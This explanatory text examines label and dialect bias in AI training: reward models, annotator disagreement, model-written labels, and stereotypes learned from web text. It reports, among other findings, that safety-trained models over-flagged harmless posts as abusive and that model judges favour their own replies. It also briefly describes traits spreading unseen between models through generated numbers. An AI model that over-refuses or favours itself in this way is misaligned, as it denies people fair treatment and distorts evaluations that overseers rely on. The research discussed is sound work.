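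These tests compared languages, not dialects of English, so they don't show whether the newest moderation models still penalise AAE. They do show that a system can fail as the 2019 classifiers did, by reacting to a word regardless of how the writer uses it. Lowering such a system's sensitivity would reduce false alarms about AAE, but as Sabadin and colleagues point out, it would also leave the dialect's speakers less protected from real abuse.

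## Preference labels and labels written by models

A *preference label* records which of two replies to a prompt an annotator thinks is better. The choice may depend on accuracy, tone, politics, length or dialect, but the label doesn't include the reason. Increasingly, a model makes the choice instead of a person.

### From choices to rewards

A reward model converts these choices into scores. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the usual method assumes that every reply has a score, r, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one reply to the other:

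P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If two replies have equal scores, people should prefer each half the time. If the scores differ by 1, people should prefer the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88%. The reward model's training penalty has the same form as the one for predicting the next token, with the annotator's choice in place of the actual next token.

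The chat model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers also penalise the chat model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best balance between the two aims is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β · r),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and β, the tilt strength, determines how far the scores can move the model. Another common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), makes the same assumption about preferences but trains the chat model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

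### A divided pool

Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer reply A to reply B nine times in ten, and the other 30% prefer B nine times in ten. The share of all choices that go to A is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

The fitted reward gap is ln(0.66 / 0.34), which is also about 0.66. If each group had its own reward model, the gap would be 2.2 in favour of A for the majority and 2.2 in favour of B for the minority. The pooled gap describes neither group, and a pool of like-minded people who mildly preferred A would have produced exactly the same one, so nothing in the reward model distinguishes the two pools.

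A chat model that maximises reward gives everyone A. People then get the reply they prefer 66% of the time overall, but those in the minority get it only 10% of the time. If the model could give each group its own favourite, everyone would get the reply they prefer 90% of the time.

How often the trained model gives A depends on the tilt strength, β. If the chat model was equally likely to give either reply before training, it will give A 66% of the time when β is 1, 96.5% when β is 5 and 99.9% when β is 10. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can turn a small error in the rewards into a large change in behaviour. If five randomly chosen annotators judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A wins 78% of the time and the reward gap grows to 1.27.

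Whether this is label bias depends on the intended distribution. If users are evenly divided between the two tastes, the intended gap is zero, and the recorded gap is label bias caused by an unrepresentative pool of annotators. If users are split 70 to 30 like the annotators, the labels are right, though they still favour the majority's taste.

With three or more replies, a minority of annotators can sometimes gain. Suppose a chatbot could answer a question bluntly, answer it cautiously or refuse, and 55% of annotators rank the replies in that order. The other 45% rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the blunt answer last. If annotators compare every pair equally often, each reply wins the following share of its comparisons.

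| Reply | Against blunt | Against cautious | Against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Cautious | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Refusal | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A cautious answer can get the highest reward even when most annotators prefer a blunt one. With enough data and no constraint on the score each reply can get, Bradley–Terry training always ranks replies by how often, on average, annotators prefer them to the other replies. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applies the result to data that don't record who the annotators are. The Borda count favours replies that few people object to, so critics say it rewards blandness.

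The winner also depends on choices unrelated to anyone's preferences. If the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair, the blunt answer wins because it beats both other answers. It also wins if the refusal was never among the candidates. Halpern and colleagues worry about near-duplicates, since the candidates are usually samples from a language model and several paraphrases of one answer can change the scores of the others.

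Real reward models may obscure disagreement more than this theory predicts, because they are trained on few labels for each pair and have to generalise. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. This happened even when the training data included every annotator's label.

### Feedback from different groups

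Preference labels have often come from small groups of similar people. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, the developers of one influential early model used about 40 mostly English-speaking labellers and acknowledged that this group did not represent everyone the model would affect.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of annotators matters by training models on feedback from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People who rated the same reply disagreed about 85% of the time.

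Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. Agreement within each group was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', as did models trained on white participants' ratings compared with Black participants'. These differences probably arose because stricter ratings change a model more.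 Black participants had been more satisfied with the original replies, so their ratings would have changed the models less.

GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time. A lower toxicity score therefore mostly means that a model moved closer to GPT-4o-mini's standard. Researchers would have to ask women to find out whether they prefer a model trained on women's ratings.

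How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement between raters made a larger difference than which group's ratings they used. The table shows how much training reduced toxicity when they combined the same people's ratings in different ways.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
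| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues take this as support for preserving disagreement. However, averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all, even though it discards the individual ratings, so the benefit may come from recording how strongly raters felt overall. The poor result for unanimous replies may reflect a lack of data, since raters agreed on so few.

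*Reward Model Perspectives* examined the opinions that seven finished reward models favour. It put multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys to each model, converted the scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, tended to be similar across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67. It was higher within some categories, reaching 0.91 for income groups, but only 0.30 for ethnicity. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

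This result is surprising for systems that developers mostly build elsewhere, and the method may explain part of it. Reward models learn to compare replies, and their training does not make the scores match shares of a population. If a model's scores are close together, the percentages will be nearly even and will resemble those of any divided group. The study also found that some reward models scored stereotyped answers highest, although the stereotypes varied between models. It found that instructions to adopt a group's perspective did not remove these leanings.

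### Dialect in reward models

The toxicity studies found that classifiers penalise African American English (AAE). In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar bias against the dialect, which they call African American Language, in 17 reward models. They used the 1,843 non-programming items from RewardBench, a public test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse reply. Software then rewrote the prompts and replies in AAE, using ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

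All 17 models were less accurate at picking the better reply in African American English (AAE) than in mainstream English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One item asked for the PIN of a partner's phone. When the prompt was in mainstream English, one reward model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that supplied a PIN. It reversed that ranking when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

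The researchers also compared each model's scores for the same reply in the two dialects. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Even when the prompt was in AAE, every model scored a mainstream reply above one in AAE. A chat model trained on such scores would learn to answer AAE speakers in mainstream English.

The results were mixed when people had written both versions. On 2,365 such pairs, mostly from social media, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAE and two showed no clear preference. These texts had no prompts and looked little like a chatbot's replies, so they were a poor test of reward models. The automatic translations had a weakness too. In an earlier check of the spelling rules, AAE speakers rated the meaning as well preserved (4.69 out of 5) but the naturalness as only moderate (3.01). Only the AAE texts had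 been translated automatically, so some of their lower scores may be a response to awkward writing.

Mire and colleagues found very little AAE in the datasets used to train reward models, which they blame partly on selection bias. They don't show that annotators disliked AAE. The drop in accuracy is the clearest sign of harm, because speakers of any dialect would want the model to recognise the better answer. It is less clear that a chatbot should reply in AAE, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

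Bias in a reward model may also predate its preference labels, because developers build reward models from existing language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models from two open language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships. In existing reward models from a single developer, the top answers had been variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.

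Training on preferences narrowed this difference, but the two came close together only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. In a pair of reward models that another team had trained by a different method, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons. The experiment measured general values, not prejudice against groups, but it shows that reward models trained on the same annotators' judgements can differ. An auditor who finds a bias in a reward model should therefore not assume that the annotators caused it.

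### Opposite winners, same ranking

Developers also use preference labels to rank finished models. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines whether it matters who supplies them. Jha used MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between replies from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each comparison. To avoid breaking ties, Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts.

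The experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these comparisons, but both groups' labels put the six models in the same order. The same thing happened in a second collection, where a benchmark's authors and outside experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

Both findings can be true because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose experts prefer chatbot A to chatbot B in 560 of 1,000 comparisons, and crowdworkers reverse 92 of the results. If 50 reversals go against A and 42 go in its favour, A wins 552 times and still ranks above B. If all 92 go against A, it wins only 468 times and drops below B.

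The ranking also stayed the same partly by luck. Switching between the two groups changed a model's win rate by up to 2.8 percentage points, and two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that there was a 28% chance of at least one of the six models changing places. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the chance would be 86%, and with twenty, a change would be almost certain.

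Some of the 9.2% may be ordinary inconsistency rather than a difference between experts and crowdworkers. The two experts disagreed with each other on half the comparisons in the whole collection. Comparing two pairs of experts would show how often similar panels reach opposite judgements.

Jha argues that the difference affects any use of individual labels, including training reward models, deciding which items need a human annotator, and checking whether a model judges as people do. Jha tested only the last. For reward models, random reversals should matter little in a large dataset. But if crowdworkers regularly marked down a certain dialect or tone, the reward model would learn that preference as readily as any other.

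The three language models that acted as judges in the test all agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts. The differences were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points on comparisons where the judge chose the same reply regardless of which came first. They were smaller when Jha included all comparisons, and two of the three were then no longer statistically significant. If a developer reports that a judge "agrees with humans" 80% of the time, that figure therefore depends partly on which humans were asked. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from their own preference training, but had no information about that training to test this.

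### How a model's labels inherit human judgements

Models now write many labels. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, describe a project in which three models voted on whether news sentences were biased, producing 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained on these labels did about as well as those trained on experts' labels, and better than the three models themselves. As with human annotators, voting doesn't remove errors that all three models share.

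A model annotator takes a text and instructions, gives each possible label a probability, and usually returns the most likely one. The next model then trains on that label as if a person had written it. Keeping only the most likely label can amplify a bias. Suppose web text often uses a certain dialect word in insults, and a model therefore gives harmless posts containing the word a 60% probability of being offensive. If it always returns the more likely label, it will mark all of these posts as offensive. The next classifier will learn to flag them with near certainty, and its developer will not see that the original probability was only 60%.

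Pre-training can affect a model judge's labels even when no annotator has objected to a group's writing. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges favour their own replies and, more generally, text that is easy for them to predict. They also give lower scores to text in languages with little training data. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that models assign higher probabilities to standard English even after a tweet in African American English (AAE), so a judge might mark down AAE simply because it is harder to predict.

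The format of preference labels may make this worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each paired with a standard English version with the same intent. They asked three language models to rate the tweets from 1 to 5 for traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The models rated AAE more negatively when they saw one tweet at a time, and the difference grew when they saw both versions together. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama, one of the models tested. The models rated traits, not the quality of replies, but a developer who uses a model to compare replies should check for the same effect.

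Preference training can also bias the labels that models write. Kath and colleagues report a comparison by Zhang (2025) in which models trained only with instruction tuning labelled too few posts as abusive, while models also trained on human preferences, including GPT-3.5, labelled too many. Zhang attributes the excess to safety training that taught the models to be cautious. These models are several generations old, so current ones may err differently, but the example shows how annotators' judgements about how a chatbot should behave can influence labels for other people's writing.

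Some traits may spread less visibly. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which a model told to love cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes began to favour cats too. The paper's title reflects doubt about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar transfer through a judge's scores alone. Both papers concern harmless preferences for animals, and a prejudice may not spread in the same way.

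Human judgement also enters a model's labels through the prompt, where developers often show a model judge a few examples of correct decisions. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples that mostly showed accepted answers raised a judge's acceptance rate to about 82%, 20 to 30 percentage points above the human consensus. Examples skewed equally towards rejection made almost no difference. In one test with such examples, the judge accepted 58.0% of answers, compared with 56.5% for people.

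### Tests of model annotators

Several recent tests have found less demographic bias than these mechanisms might suggest. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, had three models label four collections of comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, and checked whose labels the models matched. The predicted chance of agreement ranged only from 46% to 55% across all the groups. The models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity collections. The amount of disagreement among annotators about a text predicted the models' agreement far better than an annotator's gender, race or education did.

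Brown and colleagues conclude that underrepresenting particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data. This may be too reassuring, because they combined all non-white annotators into one group, which could hide differences in opposite directions. They also compared groups of annotators, not groups of writers, so a model that matched Black and white annotators' labels equally often could still flag too many harmless posts in AAE.

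The study also left out age. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) included it in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, which tested GPT-5.2 and seven other models on two of the same collections. They compared the models' average ratings with those of each age group. GPT-5.2's ratings were furthest from those of people over 50. For offensiveness, its estimate of their average rating was off by more than 24 percentage points with each of three prompts. The error was largest, at 28 points, when the prompt told it to answer as a person of that age.

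*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) also reports that mismatches with demographic groups persist across models and tasks, although the group a model most resembles can vary. Its disagreement with Brown and colleagues is therefore partly about which characteristics researchers examine and how they measure a match.

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for model annotators. They asked models and people to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared these estimates with labels from at least 50 members of the relevant group for each of 120 comments. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. For women's judgements, the model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

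The explanation lies in the sources of error. If k annotators each make an estimate, the expected squared error of their average is

bias² + ρV + (1 − ρ)V / k,

where V is the variance of one annotator's estimates and ρ is the correlation between different annotators' errors. Suppose half of all women would find a comment toxic. One woman's yes-or-no label has no bias, but its expected squared error is 0.25, and the average of four women's labels has an error of 0.0625. A model that always answers 25% has the same error as those four women. Asking the model again doesn't help, because the error is all bias. Asking 50 women reduces theirs to 0.005.

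Many projects can afford only a few labels per item, and for them a model can therefore be the better choice. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse for small or very specific groups, because the training data contain little about them or mostly stereotypes. They also found that letting a model reason at length could make its estimates worse, because it began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say.

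Results for English may not carry over to other languages. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments. The labels changed with the wording of the instructions and with the identity the prompt assigned to the annotator, such as male or female. Larger models were not reliably better. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more accurate. Hasan and colleagues count any change of label between identities as bias, but men and women sometimes judge comments differently. Some of the changes could therefore match real differences, and checking this would require labels from actual men and women.

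### What changes when a model replaces people

A model doesn't get tired, fear losing its pay or suffer from reading thousands of abusive posts. It also gives much the same answer each time, which removes random error. This consistency is a drawback if the aim is to record how people differ, because ten labels from one model contain little more information than one.

Models also add their own errors. Jha's three model judges reversed between 24% and 45% of their verdicts when the two replies swapped places. One judge matched its earlier verdicts only 47% of the time after Jha changed the required answer format. A developer can reduce the effect of order by showing the judge every pair in both orders, but the effect of format is easy to miss.

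People still choose the standard the model applies when they write the instructions, select the examples and decide whose labels count as correct in testing. Some developers replace many individual preference labels with a written set of principles, as the Apertus team did for controversial prompts. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) points out that such documents reflect their designers' position in society, and that models often fail to follow them. People can at least read and criticise written principles, but not the unstated reasons behind individual preference labels.

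Mehrotra and colleagues propose having a model write most labels and collecting human labels mainly from the groups whose judgements it predicts badly. They collect a few human labels, estimate where the model's errors are largest, and spend more of the remaining budget on those groups. They then use weights to correct for the uneven sampling. For offensiveness, this reduced the error for people over 50 to about 5 percentage points. Spreading the human labels evenly did almost as well for that group (5.6 points) and had a lower average error across all ages (3.9 points, against 6.0 with targeting), so most of the benefit came from including human labels rather than from targeting them.

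Even an accurate prediction of a group's judgements doesn't give the group a say in the result. Amin and colleagues accept that people can't be replaced where a decision's legitimacy depends on their taking part. A platform could predict fairly well how women would judge its rules on harassment, but the women would have no chance to object to the question or to change their minds after discussing it.

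## How unfiltered web text teaches stereotypes

Pre-training involves no annotators, but a model still learns to associate nurses with women and carpenters with men. It picks up these associations from how often words occur together in its corpus.

### From frequencies to expectations

In the earlier example, where "she" follows "the nurse said that" nine times in ten and "he" once, a model has the lowest penalty when it predicts exactly those shares. Training gets it there in small steps. Let p be the probability that the model currently gives "she". Each "she" in the text raises the model's score for that word, relative to "he", in proportion to 1 − p, and each "he" lowers it in proportion to p. The average push is therefore

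0.9 · (1 − p) − 0.1 · p = 0.9 − p.

Next-token training penalises a model for exaggerating a pattern as well as for ignoring it. Training pushes p up from 0.5 until it reaches 0.9, and pushes it back down if it goes higher. A model that gave "she" a probability of 0.99 would have an average penalty of 0.47, compared with 0.33 at 0.9.

Few phrases occur often enough for a model to learn each one separately. It uses the same parameters for similar contexts, so a sentence like "the nurse picked up her bag" also affects what it predicts after "the nurse said that", and perhaps after "the midwife said that". The resulting stereotype matters most when the context doesn't indicate gender. After "Mr Hall, the senior nurse, said that", a good model expects "he". Without such a clue, the model gets the lowest average training penalty by predicting "she" and "he" in the proportions that people have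 used them for nurses in similar sentences.

A model learns openly prejudiced sentences in the same way. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the writer believes the sentence, quotes it to refute it or is joking, although the model can learn the contexts in which each kind of sentence appears.

If models learn stereotypes as part of learning language, models with better language skills should show more of them. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) found this pattern in 16 standard models. Those that did better on tests of grammar and general knowledge also preferred stereotyped sentences to non-stereotyped ones more often (correlation 0.75). In a small model the researchers trained themselves, bias appeared early and then levelled off, while language ability kept improving. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, cites a study in which occupational gender bias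 instead kept fluctuating after the training loss had stopped falling.

### How a tendency becomes a rule

A model writes by choosing words based on the probabilities it assigns them. If it always picks the most likely word, it calls every nurse of unstated gender "she", raising the share from 90% in the corpus to 100% in the output. Many systems instead draw words at random after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called *temperature*, T. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the 90% unchanged, while 0.7 raises it to 96%.

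The classic measurement of such exaggeration, from 2017, concerns image captions. Shah and colleagues describe a collection in which 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mention a woman. Models trained on it predicted a woman 63% of the time. Uncertainty about a small share of the pictures is enough to produce this increase. Suppose a model can't detect the person's gender in 12% of the pictures, labels all of those "woman", and labels the rest correctly. Its share of women is then 0.88 × 58% + 12%, or about 63%. Shah and colleagues call this exaggeration *overamplification* and treat it as a separate source of bias because it can arise even when the data match the intended distribution.

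Claims that language models amplify stereotypes are often based on comparisons with the world rather than with the models' training text. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) found that models were three to six times more likely to choose an occupation that fits the stereotype of a person's gender. The choices were more skewed than both official job statistics and people's beliefs about who does which job. *Language Model Behavior* cites a study that found the opposite, with gender bias slightly weaker than in American labour statistics. Neither comparison shows whether the models exaggerated the stereotypes in their training text. A model could match its training text exactly and still be more stereotyped than the labour market if, for example, men make up a smaller share of the nurses in the text than of those in the workforce.

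### Whether this is label bias

If a label is any answer a model is trained to reproduce, the next token is a label. When "she" follows "nurse" more often than it should for some use, the labels differ from the intended ones by gender, which fits the definition of label bias.

The main objection to calling this label bias is that no annotator judged the text. If an annotator wrongly labels a harmless post offensive, someone else can correct the label. But a writer who calls a particular nurse "she" is usually right, as are the writers of the other sentences about nurses. Only the overall pattern departs from what a developer might want. Shah and colleagues classify such associations as semantic bias, and point out that the problem isn't only which gender writes more of the text. A corpus written equally by women and men could still mention more male doctors than female ones. Other researchers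 use the term *historical bias*, a category in a 2019 framework by Suresh and Guttag for data that accurately record an unequal world.

Whether stereotypes in web text are called label bias or historical bias affects which remedy looks natural. Calling them label bias suggests having other people relabel the data, but a second annotator can't know whether a nurse in someone else's text should be "she" or "he". A developer could balance the pronoun frequencies by changing "she" to "he" in news reports, but this would make true sentences false. Calling them historical bias suggests leaving the corpus alone and deciding later how the model should behave. The name also affects who appears responsible. A company writes its annotators' instructions and can revise them. Nobody gave such instructions to the people who wrote the web text, but the developer did choose to train on it.

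It seems fair to call this label bias in a broad sense, provided that the model's purpose is specified first. A dictation program guessing a mumbled pronoun makes fewer errors if it follows the pronoun frequencies in its corpus, so its developers may want it to learn them. A program that writes job advertisements has no such reason to assume that a nurse will be a woman.

### Who writes the web, and what they leave out

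Common Crawl, the archive that most pre-training corpora draw on, samples the web unevenly. Ziems and colleagues explain that its crawler originally started from a crowdsourced list of addresses from 2008. The archive is skewed towards wikis, news sites, blogs and other sites with user-supplied content, and heavily towards English. An active minority of users writes most of the web, and people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies are overrepresented in that minority. Audits have found that hate speech and sexually explicit material are common in the archive. Duplicates distort the frequencies further, because each copy counts again in training unless developers remove it. In large mixed collections such as the Pile and RedPajama, over half of the documents have at least one duplicate.

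Reputable sources contain stereotypes too. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared the pronouns near occupation names in Wikipedia and in a corpus of general web text. In Wikipedia, "professor" was more strongly associated with masculine pronouns, and "model" with feminine ones, than in the web text, though many of the other differences were not significant. Part of the reason may be that few Wikipedia biographies are about women. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) cites a count that puts the share at less than 18%.

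Trhlik and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a corpus of 100 million words that includes children's books, subtitles and speech addressed to children. Words for men and boys made up 2.07% of the text, while words for women and girls made up 1.03%. Despite the material for children, automatic classifiers marked 3.12% of the corpus's sentences as toxic, compared with 0.95% in a corpus of books and Wikipedia articles.

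Writers also leave out what they expect readers to assume, a habit that researchers call *reporting bias*. For example, a corpus might describe 1,000 nurses, 900 of them women. If writers specify "male nurse" for half of the men and "female nurse" for one in a hundred of the women, the corpus will label 50 nurses as male and 9 as female. Men then make up 85% of the labelled nurses, although 90% of the pronouns are feminine. A model trained on this text will learn that a nurse is usually "she" and that "male nurse" is a more common phrase than "female nurse". Both patterns accurately describe how people write, and from them the model learns that a nurse is a woman unless someone mentions otherwise.

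### From an open corpus to its model

Researchers need access to a model's training corpus to show that a stereotype came from it, and few developers allow this. Thaler and colleagues used Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens, and OLMo 7B, a model trained on it. For each of 220 occupations, they took 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%.

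They then gave the model openings to complete, such as "On a typical day, the carpenter", some neutral and some flattering or unflattering. For two later versions of the model, trained to answer prompts, they rephrased the openings as questions. This produced over three million responses. The table shows how far the average occupation was from an even split between men and women. A distance of 0.25 means a 75–25 split, and the maximum is 0.5.

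| Text | Distance from an even split |
|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 0.25 |
| OLMo 7B after pre-training | 0.35 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.21 |
| After preference training as well | 0.25 |

Occupations with more women in the corpus also had more women in the pre-trained model's output, whatever the prompt or sampling method. The rise from 0.25 to 0.35 looks like amplification, which the paper calls slight in one place and significant in another. Some of the rise may come from the counting method, because Thaler and colleagues discarded every response that contained both male and female words. If 75% of gendered words were male and each response contained two of them, chosen independently, 56% of responses would be all male and 6% all female. Dropping the mixed responses would leave a set that was 90% male, even without any amplification. Real responses are usually about one character,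 so the distortion would be smaller.

The corpus and the final model have the same score, but men predominated in the corpus, whereas the model over-represented women in most occupations after preference training. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the preference data caused the shift, because the preferred replies were more balanced (an average imbalance of 12.8%) than the rejected ones (20.4%). That is plausible even though both sets leaned towards men, because preference training rewards the difference between two replies and so can push a model past the balance of either set.

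A newer model in the same family shows a similar shift. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked OLMo 3 7B for stories about people in 15 occupations, without giving their gender. They used another model to identify the person's gender in each story, and it was right 90.5% of the time when tested on stories with a stated gender. Compared with the pre-trained model, the odds that a story was about a woman were 2.31 times as high after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after a final stage that rewards checkable answers. The margins of error overlap heavily, so the increase from stage to stage is less certain than the overall shift. The pre-trained model also needed a differently worded prompt, which could explain part of the first increase.

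The occupations kept roughly the same order when ranked by their share of women. If the pre-trained model made 70% of its artists women, then by the study's estimates it would make 95% of its secretaries and 1.4% of its carpenters women. Tripling the odds that a character is a woman raises these shares to 88% for artists, 98% for secretaries and only 4% for carpenters. Counting women across all the stories would show a large change, but almost every carpenter would still be a man.

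Gadhia and colleagues could not trace the shift to the instruction-tuning data. Female words were 7.7% more frequent than male ones there, but most mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. They did not run the same counts on the pre-training corpus, which leaves another result unexplained. Their pre-trained model over-represented women relative to American labour statistics in nearly all of 84 occupations, while the older OLMo under-represented them. The corpus may have changed, or the two sets of prompts may have produced different results.

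Later training also introduced a difference between stories about men and stories about women when the person's gender was stated. Stories about men became more varied in content at every stage. Stories about women became slightly more varied after instruction tuning, but after the two later stages they were no more varied than the pre-trained model's.

### Retraining on altered text

Changing the text and training again is a stronger test than comparing a corpus with a model, because even if the two agree, something else could have shaped both. *Pythia* (2023) describes an early test of this kind. Researchers repeated the last 7% of training for four models of different sizes, with every masculine pronoun in the text changed to its feminine counterpart. They then tested the models on WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the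 design", in which the model has to work out whom the pronoun refers to.

All four models became less stereotyped, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, began to favour the anti-stereotyped answer. A second test, which used stereotyped sentences, also showed a reduction, though its results were noisy. The models' general ability to predict text barely declined. The experiment shows that pronouns in the corpus affect the bias, even when the altered text is a small part of training. However, a corpus with no masculine pronouns is unlike any that a developer would use.

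In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) picked WinoBias items on which OLMo 2 showed a stereotype and swapped pronouns only in training documents that mentioned the professions concerned. They then repeated a short stretch of early training, 500 steps for a model with 1 billion parameters and 150 steps for one with 7 billion. They ran each version three times because even identical data gave slightly different models. Bias fell at both sizes, for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female.

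Some bias remained, and a parallel experiment on facts suggests why. Nadkarni and colleagues removed recent documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The models still answered the questions 31 to 67 percentage points more accurately than a method that always guesses the most common answer. Accuracy fell to that level only when the researchers removed every recent document that mentioned either half. Models therefore learn associations from more than the sentences that contain both words, so counting how often "nurse" appears near "she" probably misses part of what teaches the stereotype.

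Both experiments changed only part of the training, whereas Trhlik and colleagues trained small models from scratch, which let them alter the whole corpus. For each sentence containing a gendered word, they added a copy with the genders reversed, which made the corpus 59% longer. The model trained on it avoided most of the growth in bias that the original corpus had caused. When they instead duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences, the model showed only a small reduction in bias, so the balance of genders must have made the difference, rather than the extra length. Four repetitions with different random starting points gave the same result. These models fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, and they are too small for realistic tasks, so the researchers recommend confirming any result on larger models.

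Strictly speaking, these experiments don't isolate the effect of the labels, because swapping a pronoun also changes the model's input. In pre-training, each word is a label once and then part of the context for predicting the words after it.

A model's training objective and size can also affect which pronouns it chooses. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared models trained on the same data either to fill in missing words or to predict the next word. Those that filled in missing words chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often. Among the next-word models, larger ones chose masculine pronouns less often.

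### Prejudice against a dialect

Many stereotypes depend on cues that are harder to count and swap than pronouns, such as the use of African American English (AAE). In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the *matched guise* method from linguistics, in which listeners judge speakers by recordings in two dialects. They gave 12 language models texts in AAE, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or standard English equivalents, in this case beginning "I am so happy", and asked what the writer was like. The prompts never mentioned race. The results were similar whether or not the two texts had the same meaning.

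The researchers compared the models' adjectives with those that Americans had chosen for African Americans in four surveys between 1933 and 2012. Three older models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, all had "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" among their five strongest associations with African American English. The same three words were in the top five in the 1933 and 1951 surveys. The models' adjectives matched the 1933 survey best and matched the 2012 survey barely better than chance. On average, they were more negative than the adjectives in any of the surveys.

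The models produced much kinder adjectives when the prompt named African Americans than when it showed text written in AAE. The researchers' preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists GPT-4's strongest adjectives for African Americans as "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", and its strongest for writers of AAE as "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

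The prejudice also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The models matched writers of AAE less readily with occupations in general, and least readily with jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. The closest matches included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. In invented criminal cases, the models were more likely to convict defendants whose statements were in AAE and to sentence them to death.

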